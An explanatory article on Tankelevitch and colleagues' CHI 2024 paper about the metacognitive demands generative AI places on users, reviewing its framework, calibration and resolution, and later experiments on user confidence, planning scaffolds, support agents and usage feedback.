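# "The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI" (Tankelevitch et al., CHI 2024)

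## What does the paper claim, and what is metacognition?

*The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (2024) is a paper in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computer systems and how to make them easier to use. It concerns generative AI, which is software, such as a chatbot, that produces text, images or code in response to a written instruction (a prompt). Lev Tankelevitch is the first of its seven authors, most of them at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, England. The others are Advait Sarkar, Sean Rintel, Abigail Sellen, Viktor Kewenig, Ava Elizabeth Scott and Auste Simkute. They posted a preprint on 18 December 2023 and revised it twice over the next three months. The paper appeared in May 2024 at CHI, a major human-computer interaction conference held that year in Honolulu, where it won a Best Paper award.

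By late 2023, studies of early users had found that people struggled to write effective prompts, judge the output, and fit generative AI into their jobs. Tankelevitch and colleagues argue that all three tasks require metacognition, a person's ability to monitor and control their own thinking, and that using generative AI requires more of it than doing the same work by hand. They propose that designers could build systems that support users' metacognition or demand less of it.

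The paper makes a conceptual argument, with no experiment or new data. It argues that concepts and findings from psychology explain what early user studies had reported. This kind of argument can show that the explanation fits those reports, but not how large the metacognitive demands are or that they cause the trouble people have.

In a plain-language brief of the same title (2024), Tankelevitch argues that working successfully with generative AI takes the same abilities as managing a team. Managers first have to decide which work to delegate. They then have to know what they want, divide the work into tasks they can explain to others, judge the results, and change the plan when the results disappoint.

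In the brief's example, a person writing an email to a senior colleague without AI will usually adopt a suitable tone without consciously thinking of the word "formal". They may also know, without spelling it out, that the message should first summarise some material and then pull out the points for discussion. They don't have to make any of this explicit because they are writing the email themselves. When an AI system does the writing, the user has to tell it what they want, which means they must first notice what they want.

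The comparison with a manager illustrates the claim but isn't evidence for it. It also makes the user's task look somewhat easier than it is. A manager's staff usually know the organisation, remember last month's project and ask when an instruction makes no sense, so a manager doesn't need to be as precise as someone starting a new chat.

### Metacognition in psychology

The developmental psychologist John Flavell brought the term "metacognition" into general use in the 1970s. He distinguished metacognitive knowledge from metacognitive experiences. Metacognitive knowledge is what people believe about their own minds, tasks and strategies, such as knowing that one is bad at remembering names. Metacognitive experiences are the feelings that accompany thinking, such as the sense that a name is on the tip of one's tongue.

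Nelson and Narens (1990) gave a fuller account of the mechanism in *Metamemory*. They divided mental activity into two levels. The object level does the work, such as recalling a word or memorising a date, and the meta level holds a model of how that work is going. Monitoring is the flow of information up from the object level, which updates the model. Control is the flow of information down from the meta level, which starts, continues or stops an action. They compare this to a telephone handset, where monitoring is listening and control is speaking. Control alone gives the meta level no information about the object level, so a mind that directs itself also needs some way of monitoring itself.

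Their example is a student preparing for an exam. The student decides how well they need to know each item, studies it for a while, and asks themselves whether they would remember it in the exam. They keep studying the item, perhaps with a different technique, until they think they would, and then move to the next one.

The weak point in this loop is the student's answer. In an experiment published in 1988, Nelson and a colleague told participants to keep studying each item until they were sure they would recall it. The participants later recalled 49% of the items. Nelson and Narens left open how much motivation contributed to this result, and each participant had only one study period per item. The most natural reading is still that the participants' control worked, since they stopped studying when they felt ready, but their monitoring was inaccurate, since they felt ready too soon.

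Nelson and Narens concluded from such studies that people often have distorted views of their own minds and act on them anyway. They therefore studied introspection the way an optics researcher studies a telescope, as an instrument whose distortions are worth understanding. The argument about AI depends heavily on this tendency to act on distorted views. A user who wrongly feels able to check a chatbot's answer will stop checking too early, just as the participants stopped studying too early.

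### The paper's simplified framework

Tankelevitch and colleagues use Flavell's categories of metacognitive knowledge and metacognitive experiences as background. They focus on four monitoring and control abilities, chosen for their relevance to AI use, though psychologists have described many more metacognitive processes.

Two of the four abilities belong to monitoring. The first is self-awareness, which has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech and is mainly knowing what one is trying to achieve and how one is going about it. A tenant halfway through an angry letter to a landlord shows self-awareness by realising that the aim is to get the boiler repaired, not to get an apology. The second is keeping one's confidence at a suitable level and adjusting it as evidence comes in. A driver who leaves the map at home is relying on an estimate of how well they know the route, and should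 lower that estimate after a wrong turn.

The two control abilities concern what people do with such information. Task decomposition means breaking a task into concrete steps, such as dividing "move house" into giving notice, booking a van, and so on. Metacognitive flexibility means changing strategy when the current one fails or the task changes. For example, someone looking for lost keys might stop searching the same coat pocket and retrace their route from the front door.

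Control depends on monitoring. People have to notice that a search is failing before they abandon it, and the feelings that prompt them to notice can be misleading. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Metacognition* entry gives the example of fluency, the ease with which a person processes information. Ease often accompanies being right, as when a memory comes back quickly. But when people reason hurriedly, they overlook relevant aspects of a problem, and the ease of their own answer creates an illusion that it is correct.

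### Calibration and resolution

"Suitable" confidence can mean good calibration or good resolution, and a person can have either without the other. The paper distinguishes the two only in its footnotes. Calibration is how closely a person's overall confidence matches their overall accuracy. Resolution is how well their confidence distinguishes their correct judgements from their incorrect ones.

In an invented example of the difference, Anna and Ben each judge whether ten answers from an AI system are correct, and each gets seven judgements right. When they rate how sure they are of each judgement, Anna says 70% every time. Ben says 95% for the seven he got right and 65% for the three he got wrong.

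| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements right | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Average confidence | 70% | 86% |
| Gap between average confidence and accuracy | 0 points | 16 points too high |
| Confidence when right, minus confidence when wrong | 0 points | 30 points |

Anna is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, while Ben is overconfident but has good resolution. The last row of the table uses a simple measure from *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* (2025), which calls it discrimination.

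Suppose Anna knows that about three of her judgements are wrong but has no idea which. Ben thinks he has made one or two mistakes when he has made three, but he is better placed to correct them, because he will find all three if he rechecks the judgements he felt least sure about.

A standard scoring rule also favours Ben. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, describe the Brier score, which takes the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), squares it, and averages over all the judgements. Lower is better. Anna's score is (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) ÷ 10 = 0.21. Ben's is (7 × 0.05² + 3 × 0.65²) ÷ 10, or about 0.13. The score splits into three parts:

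Brier score = outcome variance + calibration error − resolution

The outcome variance depends only on how often a person is right, so it is 0.21 for both. Anna's other two terms are zero. Ben pays about 0.13 for poor calibration and gets back 0.21 for resolution. (The calibration error in this formula compares confidence with accuracy separately at each level of confidence, so it is stricter than the overall comparison in the table.)

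Fleming and Lau give two warnings that apply to any test of the paper's ideas. First, a single rating at the end of a session, such as "how well do you think you did?", cannot separate calibration from resolution, so researchers need a confidence rating for each judgement. Second, resolution depends partly on skill at the task itself. Someone who guesses at random cannot tell good guesses from bad ones, because the good ones are right only by chance. A person who reviews AI-written code in a programming language they barely know is close to that position, and poor resolution there may reflect missing knowledge of the language more than a general weakness in metacognition.

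### Metacognitive demand and cognitive load

Metacognitive demand is the amount of monitoring and control that a task requires. Tankelevitch and colleagues distinguish it from cognitive load, which is the total mental effort a task requires and includes metacognitive demand. In their example, typing a prompt adds to cognitive load but requires little reflection on one's own thinking, while knowing one's goals is metacognitive, even if they take few words to state.

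Total effort and metacognitive demand can therefore move in opposite directions. Dictation software would save a user the typing but leave them just as unsure of what to ask for. A chatbot that drafts a whole report may cut the total effort considerably, while more of the remaining effort goes into deciding what the report is for and whether the draft is any good. So finding that AI makes work feel easier or harder overall would not show whether the paper is right. A test has to measure monitoring and control separately from everything else that makes a task tiring.

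### Why generative AI in particular

All delegation and most software use require some metacognition. Tankelevitch and colleagues explain why generative AI should require so much by pointing to three properties of the technology, which they draw from Schellaert and colleagues (2023). Model flexibility means that a system accepts and produces a wide range of material, including free-form language, images and code. (Metacognitive flexibility is a separate concept that applies to the user.) Generality means that one system applies to a wide range of tasks. Originality means that it can generate new content.

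These properties make the systems useful, but Tankelevitch et al. argue that they also make them hard to use well. Users can see from a form with six boxes what information matters, but an empty chat box accepts almost anything, so they have to work out what is relevant. A spelling checker has one job, so users don't consider it for other tasks, whereas the question of whether to use a general system comes up for nearly every task. Because the content is new, users also can't assume that anyone has already read it.

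People who search the web also have to know what they are looking for, put it into words, judge the results and try again, as they did for decades before chatbots. One could therefore object that search engines make the same demands. Tankelevitch and colleagues reply that search engines do not combine the three properties in the same way. Schellaert and colleagues draw a similar line between generative systems and older digital assistants, which either handle a limited set of tasks or search the internet for existing content.

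The difference is clearest when the user judges the output. A search returns published documents, and the reader can consider the publisher, author and date before trusting them. A generated answer may be new text, written in response to the user's request. If it comes without sources, the user has to assess the content directly, and to do that they need to judge accurately how well they can assess it.

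The reply is persuasive about the difference between retrieval and generation. It is less useful for telling products apart, since search engines now often place a generated answer above their list of links. It also shows a difference in degree at most, because searchers need metacognition too. Tankelevitch and colleagues measured neither search nor the use of generative AI, so they argue that generative AI needs more metacognition by reasoning from what the systems can do.

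## What does generative AI demand of its users' metacognition?

Suppose someone wants a chatbot to write an email to a senior colleague, explaining where a late project stands and asking for feedback. *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (Tankelevitch et al., CHI 2024) divides such work into writing a prompt, revising it, judging the output, and deciding whether to use AI for the task at all. For each part, the paper names the abilities a user needs and cites early studies of people who had trouble. Those studies predate 2024 and today's models are far more capable, so the studies are now historical evidence about how people coped with early systems.

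### Writing the prompt

The user first has to make the tone they want explicit, which takes self-awareness. They may also need to split the job into instructions like "combine my content" and "condense into two paragraphs" (task decomposition).

Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2023) asked people with no expertise in AI to improve a chatbot by writing prompts for it. Some struggled even to begin. The researchers compared this to a barrier that amateur programmers face: "I don't even know what I want the computer to do".

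Dang and colleagues (2023) come closer to isolating the cause because they compared two ways of steering a writing tool. Writers found steering much easier when the tool worked from the text they had already typed than when they had to give it explicit instructions. Giving instructions took their attention away from their own argument. This suggests that being explicit is hard in itself, although the easier method also gave writers less control.

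The evidence on task decomposition comes from programming. Barke and colleagues studied programmers using GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as they type. Those who divided their work into small, well-defined "microtasks" used it effectively. But skilled programmers tend to divide up their work anyway, so the study can't show that decomposition made them more effective.

### Revising the prompt

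The first draft of the email is far too chatty. The user may not have mentioned in the prompt that the reader was senior, or may have chosen a setting that makes the output more random. The model may be bad at this kind of email. It could also be bad luck, since the same prompt can produce different text each time.

The right response to a poor email depends on what caused it. Rewording the prompt helps if it was vague, but wastes time if the model writes poor emails whatever the wording. Running the same prompt again is a quick way to check whether the result was due to chance. To choose well, users need a realistic view of their prompting ability and enough metacognitive flexibility to try something else when rewording fails.

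Two features of the technology make this harder. Changing one part of a prompt can alter parts of the output the user was happy with. Systems also return something plausible whether the request is "write to my boss about the project" or a sentence-by-sentence outline, so users can't easily tell how specific to be. Sarkar and colleagues call this problem "fuzzy abstraction matching".

In a study by Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, participants drew firm conclusions about a chatbot's abilities after using it very little. They also phrased their instructions politely, as they would to a person, even where other wording worked better. Tankelevitch and colleagues interpret this as poorly adjusted confidence and low metacognitive flexibility, but they acknowledge that the system gave people no feedback on their prompts.

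A simpler explanation is that participants had mistaken beliefs about language models. Someone who thinks a chatbot needs tactful handling can monitor their own thinking well and still write poor prompts. The best evidence against this explanation is that participants had the knowledge they needed once the interviewer had recommended effective prompts and shown that they worked, but they kept avoiding those prompts.

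### Judging the output

The second draft looks right, and the user has to decide whether to send it. The decision depends partly on how much they trust the system, but also on how much they trust their own judgement of the draft. They have to consider whether they know this colleague well enough to tell if the tone will annoy her, and whether they would notice a wrong deadline.

Tankelevitch and colleagues cite a 2022 chess study by Chong and colleagues, in which players' confidence in themselves predicted whether they accepted an AI system's suggested moves, while their confidence in the system did not. Generative AI can produce a whole report, which takes much more effort to check than a suggested chess move. In experiments on reasoning problems, the psychologist Rakefet Ackerman found that people settled for less certainty the longer they spent on a problem, even when they could answer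 "I don't know". If the same is true of checking AI output, people will apply lower standards to a long report than to a short email, although the report has more room for mistakes.

Users also get little feedback to help them correct their confidence. A chess player eventually learns whether a move was good, but there is no correct version of an email to compare a draft against, and a colleague who found the tone irritating may never say so.

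### Why fast, fluent output may mislead

People judge how well they are thinking partly by how easy it feels. In one experiment that the paper cites, people rated answers as more correct simply because the answers appeared sooner after the question. In another, a faster web search made people more confident that they would remember what they had found, though the speed did not appear to affect their memory.

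Tankelevitch and colleagues suggest that generative AI could have a similar effect. A polished email that appears within seconds may raise the user's confidence in both the email and their ability to judge it. In other experiments, more confident people spent less time thinking and changed their minds less often, so the user would then check the email less carefully.

This is an extrapolation, since none of those experiments used generative AI. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes a similar pattern in newer research, in which instant, fluent answers remove the feeling of difficulty that normally prompts people to check, especially novices. But a scoping review maps what other researchers have reported, so it can't separate the effect of fluency from that of haste or lack of interest.

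The paper also cites a finding that the effect works in reverse. Alter and colleagues (2007) reported that people did better on deceptive reasoning problems printed in a degraded font, supposedly because the difficulty made them think more carefully. In *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, Meyer, Frederick, Ackerman and colleagues (2015) combined the data from that experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it and found no effect. Average scores were 1.43 out of 3 with easy fonts and 1.42 with hard ones, according to a blog post by The Learning Scientists (2016). Hard fonts slowed people down slightly, but Meyer and colleagues found little sign that the fonts made people reason more analytically, and no benefit under any of the conditions they examined, including different levels of cognitive ability.

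Tankelevitch and colleagues presented the 2007 result as settled nine years after this replication, and their argument is better without it. Their claim that ease inflates confidence still stands, because it rests on other experiments, which Meyer and colleagues did not re-examine. But the font result was the paper's example of how added difficulty can improve reasoning. Without it, there is little reason to think that a chatbot could get people to check an email properly just by making the text harder to read.

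### Two later studies of users' confidence

In 2024, Tankelevitch et al. knew of no research that had both measured and manipulated users' self-confidence with generative AI. Two sets of experiments have since measured it, but they varied whether people had AI help and did not manipulate self-confidence directly, so they fill only part of the gap.

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (published in a journal in 2026 as *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*), gave 246 people 20 logic questions from the US Law School Admission Test. Participants had to prompt ChatGPT at least once per question. They rated their confidence in each answer and, at the end, estimated how many they had answered correctly. On average, they answered 12.98 correctly but estimated 16.50. Well over half said they had relied heavily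 on ChatGPT, typically pasting in the question and accepting the answer.

These figures can't show whether ChatGPT caused the overconfidence, since people often overestimate themselves without it. The second experiment, which had 452 participants, therefore included a group that worked alone. The researchers also promised extra money for accurate estimates.

| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
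| Average score out of 20 | 13.31 | 9.71 |
| Average estimate of own score | 17.13 | 13.62 |
| Overestimate (calibration) | 3.82 | 3.91 |
| Separation of right from wrong answers (resolution) | 0.62 | 0.61 |

The last row is roughly the probability that a person was more confident in one of their right answers than in one of their wrong ones, so 0.5 is chance level. Resolution was poor in both groups. On a 100-point scale, ChatGPT users' confidence averaged 86 for right answers and 83 for wrong ones.

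People using ChatGPT monitored themselves badly, but no worse than people working alone. If fluent output had inflated their confidence, one would expect them to overestimate their scores by more, and they didn't. This result calls for some caution, because their scores were closer to the maximum of 20, which left them less room to overestimate. In the first experiment, ChatGPT users were more overconfident than an earlier sample of people without AI, but a group tested in the same study is a better comparison.

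Knowing about AI did not protect people either. In both experiments, participants who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more.

Planning an event, like writing an email, can be done well in many ways, whereas a logic question has one right answer. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked participants to plan four events, including a dinner party and a staff retreat, and to rate their confidence in themselves and in AI before and after each one. In the first experiment, 200 people could choose to see GPT-4's advice, from which the researchers had secretly removed an important step. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people either to receive advice on two of the events or to work alone throughout, and they removed three steps from each piece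 of advice.

In the randomised experiment, people with advice covered 55.5% of the steps in a model plan, against 43.5% for people without it. But they included only 18% of the steps that the researchers had removed, while people without advice included 25%. A language model did the scoring. The advice made plans fuller overall but seems to have discouraged some people from thinking about what was missing.

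Colombatto and colleagues conclude that receiving advice makes people more confident both in AI and in themselves. The evidence is clear for confidence in AI but much weaker for self-confidence. On average, people who received advice ended up no more confident in themselves than people who did not. The conclusion about self-confidence rests on a barely significant interaction (p = .042), in which advice left people who had been unsure before the task somewhat more confident afterward than they would otherwise have been, and people who had been sure somewhat less. The advice also did not affect people's confidence about a later event that they planned alone.

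They also report "calibration", meaning the correlation between people's confidence before planning and the completeness of their plans. This is closer to resolution, which is whether confidence rises and falls with quality, but it mixes differences between people with differences between one person's plans. In the first experiment, among people who asked for advice, the more confident wrote slightly less complete plans. Randomly assigned advice had no reliable effect on the correlation, so the earlier result may be due more to who asks for advice than to how advice affects them.

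### Deciding whether to use AI at all

Before writing any prompt, the user could have decided to write the email themselves. A two-line note is often quicker to type than to describe, and writing an email about a late project might help the user work out why the project is late. Choosing an automation strategy with such trade-offs in mind takes self-awareness about where AI fits into one's work, a realistic comparison of how well one would do with and without it, and the flexibility to change habits that aren't working.

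Engineers who automate part of driving decide in advance what the machine and the driver will each do. With a general chatbot, users make that decision themselves, often with no training. Sarkar describes the wider change as a move from production to "critical integration", in which people produce less themselves and spend more effort judging AI output and fitting it into a larger piece of work.

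Some early evidence comes from the Copilot study by Barke and colleagues, in which some less experienced programmers relied on Copilot before attempting a task themselves. Other programmers felt it pushed them to write code before they had worked out an overall design, and some who had used it before turned it off because it interrupted them too much. Tankelevitch and colleagues think the novices may have lacked self-awareness, and they see metacognitive flexibility in the programmers who turned Copilot off.

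The paper's interpretation of the novices' behavior is open to doubt, because a beginner who lets Copilot generate code first may have correctly judged that it writes better code than they do. The paper also cites a study by Kazemitabaar and colleagues that found no evidence of over-reliance among novices learning to program with generative AI.

Research on cognitive offloading provides better evidence that confidence shapes these decisions. People who are less confident in their abilities use external reminders more, even after researchers account for their actual performance. Colombatto and colleagues found a similar pattern with generative AI. Participants asked for advice on 81% of events and were more likely to ask when they had less confidence in their own planning or more confidence in AI. So someone who writes good emails but doubts their ability may give AI work they would have done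 better themselves.

A good strategy may also affect how much people gain from AI. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe et al., 2026) mentions a field experiment in which access to a language model improved consultants' creative performance, particularly among those who used metacognitive strategies. Tankelevitch and colleagues would predict this result, though consultants who use such strategies may differ from other consultants in more ways than this.

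### Will more capable agents remove these demands?

Much of this concerns a person exchanging messages with a chatbot, but AI agents can carry out many steps without further instructions. An agent with access to the user's mailbox could see how they usually write to this colleague, find the latest project figures, plan the message and send it. One could therefore object that agents will take over setting goals and splitting up tasks, and that the demands the paper describes will fade.

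Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) reply to this objection in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*. All five authors also worked on the 2024 paper. They argue that when one instruction sets off a longer chain of actions, people have fewer chances to step in, and each one matters more. A vague request to a chatbot produces a poor draft, which the user can fix. The same request to an agent may lead to hours of work in the wrong direction, or to an email that a colleague has already read. Checking also becomes harder, because the user has to assess everything the agent did.

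The reply is convincing about the harm mistakes can do, but less convincing about metacognitive demand. A decision can have serious consequences and still be easy to make. If people specify and verify less often, the total demand on them could fall even as each mistake does more damage. Kewenig and colleagues can't settle this with their own experiment, because its participants used an AI writing assistant rather than an autonomous agent.

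Agents also seem likely to relieve people of some demands more than others. An agent can often split a job into steps from the request alone, but it can't as easily work out an aim that the user hasn't settled on. If the user doesn't know whether they want feedback on the project or forgiveness for the delay, the agent can ask, but the user still has to work out the answer.

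## What support does the paper propose, and does it work?

A person who uses a chatbot to write an email to a senior colleague about a late project can struggle at every stage, from knowing what to ask for to judging the draft. *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* proposes that designers can help by building in support that improves users' metacognition or by designing systems that demand less of it. Tankelevitch and colleagues acknowledge that the two approaches overlap, and they illustrate the first with mock-ups of existing products.

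### Improving users' metacognition

The paper describes three kinds of support. One is planning support, which helps users define their goals and break the task into steps. In a mock-up based on ChatGPT, the user types in a task and the system responds with a step-by-step guide. The system can add examples of how to do each step, and the user can skip the guide if the task doesn't need one. For the email, the steps might be to decide what the colleague needs to know, what feedback to ask for, and then what tone to take.

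Self-evaluation support prompts users to reflect on what they know, how they are working and how confident they should be. In a mock-up of Microsoft Copilot, a user types a vague request for a proposal, and a message appears beside the chat suggesting that more thought now could save editing later. The suggestion is based on the user's earlier prompts.

Self-management support concerns time, setting and workflow. In a mock-up of GitHub Copilot, programmers see a question about whether they understand a complex piece of code. They can put the question off, or change a proficiency setting to see fewer of them.

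A system that splits up the task, like the ChatGPT mock-up, may plan for users without making them better at planning. To find out, researchers would have to remove the support and see whether people still planned better.

### Reducing the demand

The second route moves some of the monitoring from the user to the interface. If the email is too chatty, the system could show which parts of the prompt influenced the tone, which would help the user tell whether the prompt or the model is at fault. It could also highlight the sentences where the model's uncertainty is highest, so the user knows what to check first. This only helps if those sentences are the most likely to be wrong. An explanation full of unfamiliar terms can be useful too, because users may realize from it that they don't know enough to judge the output.

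Settings are harder to get right. Many systems have a "temperature" setting that controls how random the output is. An experienced user might raise it to get a wider range of ideas for a product name and lower it to summarise a budget. For a novice, the same setting adds to the metacognitive demand, because they have to work out whether it matters for their task and, when an email turns out badly, whether the setting was the cause. Tankelevitch and colleagues cite a study by Perry and colleagues in which half of the people using an AI coding assistant never adjusted its settings, even though many of them produced insecure code. The paper suggests offering novices a limited set of choices, but leaves open how many settings are too many.

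### The paper's two hypotheses

Tankelevitch and colleagues hypothesise that better metacognition will improve the quality of what people produce with AI. They also think support will plausibly reduce cognitive load overall. Reading steps and answering questions take effort, but people may save more effort than that by monitoring and directing their thinking better.

Tankelevitch et al. expect the balance to improve over time, as users learn the strategies and the system gradually withdraws its prompts. They cite an earlier study in which students' performance improved most when the prompts faded out at a pace adapted to the learner.

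The load hypothesis is hard to refute with a short experiment because load that rises at first could still fall later. The paper also argues that some extra effort is worthwhile if it leads to better work.

### A test of planning support

Kewenig and colleagues reported a randomised experiment on planning support in October 2026. They analysed data from 297 workers in the United States, who each wrote two workplace briefs with an AI assistant, in varying order. One was a proposal on whether a city should give its employees a four-day week, and the other advised a client on launching hybrid work. Everyone used a chat panel connected to GPT-5.3, next to an editable document.

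For the first brief only, 153 of the workers also had a metacognitive scaffold, an interface feature that helps users plan, check or direct their own thinking. After they typed a request, a panel appeared with fields for the message, the reader, the effect on the reader, the main objective and the level of detail. A second panel offered ways to analyse the problem, a structure for the brief and points to consider. The system tailored both panels to each request and only then drafted the text. The other 144 workers could do the same planning in the chat, but nothing prompted them to.

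An AI model, GPT-5.4, graded all 594 briefs from 1 to 4 on seven criteria. The scaffold group's first briefs scored 0.29 standard deviations higher than the comparison group's (g = 0.29), and their second briefs, written without the scaffold, scored 0.21 higher. Both effects are small. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen brief from the scaffold group would score higher than one from the comparison group about 58% of the time in the first task and 56% in the second.

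| | Scaffold group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| **First brief** | | |
| Time taken | 27.8 minutes | 16.4 minutes |
| Cognitive load (1–10) | 4.71 | 3.96 |
| Helpfulness of the AI (1–5) | 4.40 | 4.77 |
| Sense of control (1–5) | 3.78 | 4.09 |
| **Second brief, no scaffold for anyone** | | |
| Time taken | 10.8 minutes | 10.6 minutes |
| Cognitive load (1–10) | 4.08 | 3.93 |
| Quality of prompting (0–39) | 14.43 | 11.07 |
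| **Three days later** | | |
| Could name the first topic | 64.6% | 45.6% |
| Could name the second topic | 54.4% | 38.0% |

The better first briefs support the quality hypothesis, and the second briefs, which were also better, are stronger evidence because people could no longer rely on the panels to do their planning.

The size of the improvement in the briefs is less certain. The AI model's grades agreed only moderately with those of human raters (0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers had removed all formatting before the model graded the briefs, because the scaffold group used more headings and an early check showed that layout affected the grades. The human raters graded 107 of the briefs with the formatting intact. They scored the scaffold group more than 0.4 points higher in each task, while the model scored it less than 0.1 points higher. The largest gain in the human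 grades was in feasibility, where the model's grades showed no reliable difference.

Time alone probably doesn't explain the better first briefs, since people who took longer didn't write better ones once the researchers accounted for group. But no group spent the extra 11 minutes planning on paper or answering a fixed list of questions, so the experiment can't show that the tailored panels were necessary. It also tested the two panels together, so either one might account for most of the benefit.

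### What people learned from the scaffold

Kewenig and colleagues also had an AI model score people's prompts for the second brief on how clearly they stated a goal and how well they divided up the task. The scaffold group did better on both.

In the second task, 119 of the 297 people (40%) pasted in at least half of the task reminder or the scenario description instead of writing their own prompt, and the researchers gave them a score of zero. Fewer people did this in the scaffold group (37%) than in the comparison group (44%). Without these people, the average scores work out to about 22.8 for the scaffold group and 19.7 for the comparison group, so the scaffold group's lead isn't only due to less pasting.

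Kewenig and colleagues call the pasting the most complete form of overreliance, because people handed over even the job of specifying the work, despite a bonus for the best briefs. It could also have been a sensible way to start, since the researchers had already written a good description of the work. People often have no such description to paste at work, so the 40% figure may not apply there.

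It is also unclear how general the learning was. Participants wrote both briefs in one session, and both were persuasive documents about working arrangements. They could have remembered the panel's fields and used them as a checklist for the second brief. That would be useful, but much narrower than becoming better at planning, and the experiment can't show whether participants would remember even the checklist a week later.

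People's own reports suggest another possibility, that the scaffold kept people planning as they normally would, while those using the ordinary chat planned less than usual. Before the study, the groups gave similar ratings for how much they usually break tasks into smaller steps (4.0 out of 5 in the scaffold group and 3.8 in the comparison group). Asked afterwards whether they had done so for the first brief, the scaffold group averaged 4.0 and the comparison group 3.2. This was the only one of 13 questions about metacognition on which the groups reliably differed. The scaffold group did not reliably report setting clearer goals, although its later prompts stated goals more clearly.

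The recall results are the weakest. Only 159 people completed the follow-up survey, about half of those invited. The share who returned was nearly the same in both groups, and the results also favoured the scaffold when missing answers were filled in statistically. But the estimates are so imprecise that the true effect could be tiny or very large. The test was also easy, because people only had to name a topic and still got credit if they mixed up the two topics. The survey also asked what people remembered of their briefs' content, but Kewenig and colleagues report results only for the topics.

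They did not preregister the study, meaning they did not publicly commit to their analyses in advance. This matters because several results only just reach the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .05), including the quality of the second briefs (p = .037) and recall of the second topic (p = .046). Slightly different analysis choices might have changed these results.

### Productive friction

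The results for cognitive load do not support the paper's second hypothesis, at least for first-time users, because the scaffold took more effort than it saved. In the second task, the groups' loads did not reliably differ, so people who had used the scaffold wrote better prompts without clearly working harder. But the hypothesis concerns people who use support repeatedly as it is gradually withdrawn, and the researchers removed the support all at once after a single task.

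Kewenig and colleagues call this pattern "productive friction", meaning support that takes more effort and feels less helpful but improves the result. The 2024 paper had already questioned the assumption that interfaces should always be easy to use. Hard-to-read fonts also add friction, but they have not reliably improved reasoning. The friction here is different because deciding who a brief is for is part of writing it.

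The experiment doesn't show that the friction produces the benefit, although the name suggests it does. People with the scaffold reported more difficulty with prompting, managing the AI tool and keeping track of ideas, and felt more rushed and frustrated. They did not reliably report working harder on their arguments or on the structure of the brief, so much of the extra effort seems to have gone into operating the tool. Some participants wanted more time to learn it, or a way to lock sentences they were happy with. A better design might produce the same gains with less friction.

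People will turn off a support that feels unhelpful. The benefit appears only once the work is finished, and writers rarely see the worse brief they would have written without it. Kewenig and colleagues suggest spreading the planning questions across the writing process and explaining why each choice matters.

### Questions from a support agent

An agent can also support people by asking questions while they work. In *Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation*, Gmeiner, Luo and colleagues (2025) asked 20 mechanical designers to create an engine bracket with a generative design tool that was new to them. Fifteen had help from a voice agent that a person secretly controlled. Depending on the group, the agent only asked questions, encouraged planning and sketching while offering suggestions, or gave whatever support an outside expert thought best.

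Designers with an agent scored 3.5 out of 5 on average for the feasibility of their brackets, and every designer without one scored 1. One designer realised that a tool wouldn't fit, and corrected the design, after the agent asked how the space around the bolts would affect servicing. But questions also led one designer to doubt a correct setting and change it for the worse, and another to become more convinced of a mistake while explaining it.

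The gap in scores is large, but it may reflect expert help more than metacognition. The people behind the agent knew the task well, watched the designer's screen and could time a question to a mistake they had just seen, so a question about bolts would also be a hint about them. With only five designers in each group, Gmeiner and colleagues could not reliably compare the kinds of support.

### Feedback on how people use AI

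Maier and colleagues (September 2026) instead tested whether a form of self-evaluation support would help people learn a skill they could later use without AI. In their preregistered experiment, 704 adults in the United Kingdom practised ten fraction problems and then took a six-question test alone. Most could practise with an AI assistant that gave guidance by default and a full answer only on request.

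After each practice problem, some participants saw a short AI-written summary of how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and something to notice about their own understanding. A bar showed how the work was split, from "All with you" to "Mostly the assistant". The summary never included advice to use the assistant less.

The feedback roughly halved the odds that a person would ask for a full answer on a given problem (odds ratio 0.47). It also raised the odds of getting a test question right (odds ratio 1.51), and average scores rose from about 60% to 65%. Both results passed the one-sided tests the researchers had registered in advance, but would narrowly miss the usual threshold in a two-sided test. People with feedback scored about the same as people who had practised without AI (67% against 65%), so the feedback did not clearly make AI practice better than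 working alone.

Some participants instead earned fewer points for a correct answer if they had asked for more help. This made them use the assistant less overall, but did not reliably reduce requests for full answers or improve test scores. Kewenig and colleagues found that their scaffold increased mental effort, but people who received the feedback did not report reliably more effort than people who had the assistant alone. This may be because reading a short summary is easier than filling in two panels.

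Maier and colleagues call the feedback "metacognitive", but it is unclear whether it worked by improving metacognition. If it had made people better at judging their own knowledge, one might expect better calibration (how closely their judgments matched their performance) or resolution (how well their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones). Participants predicted their test scores and rated their confidence in each answer, but neither calibration nor resolution differed reliably between conditions. The result for resolution is weak evidence either way, because the researchers had to exclude 303 people who got every test question right or every one wrong.

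The feedback might instead have improved self-awareness by showing people how much of the work they were handing over. Someone can notice that they keep asking for full answers without getting better at judging whether their own answer is right. Improved self-awareness would also fit the study's finding that, after asking for one full answer, people asked for another on the next problem 70% of the time without feedback and 56% with it.

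Embarrassment could produce the same pattern. A bar that reads "Mostly the assistant" may feel like criticism even if the text beside it is neutral, and people might change their behavior to avoid seeing it again. In either case, they would get more practice, which could improve their test scores. Researchers could begin to separate the two explanations by asking people how many full answers they had requested and checking whether those who had received feedback answered more accurately.

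## How is the paper connected to the Tools for Thought workshop?

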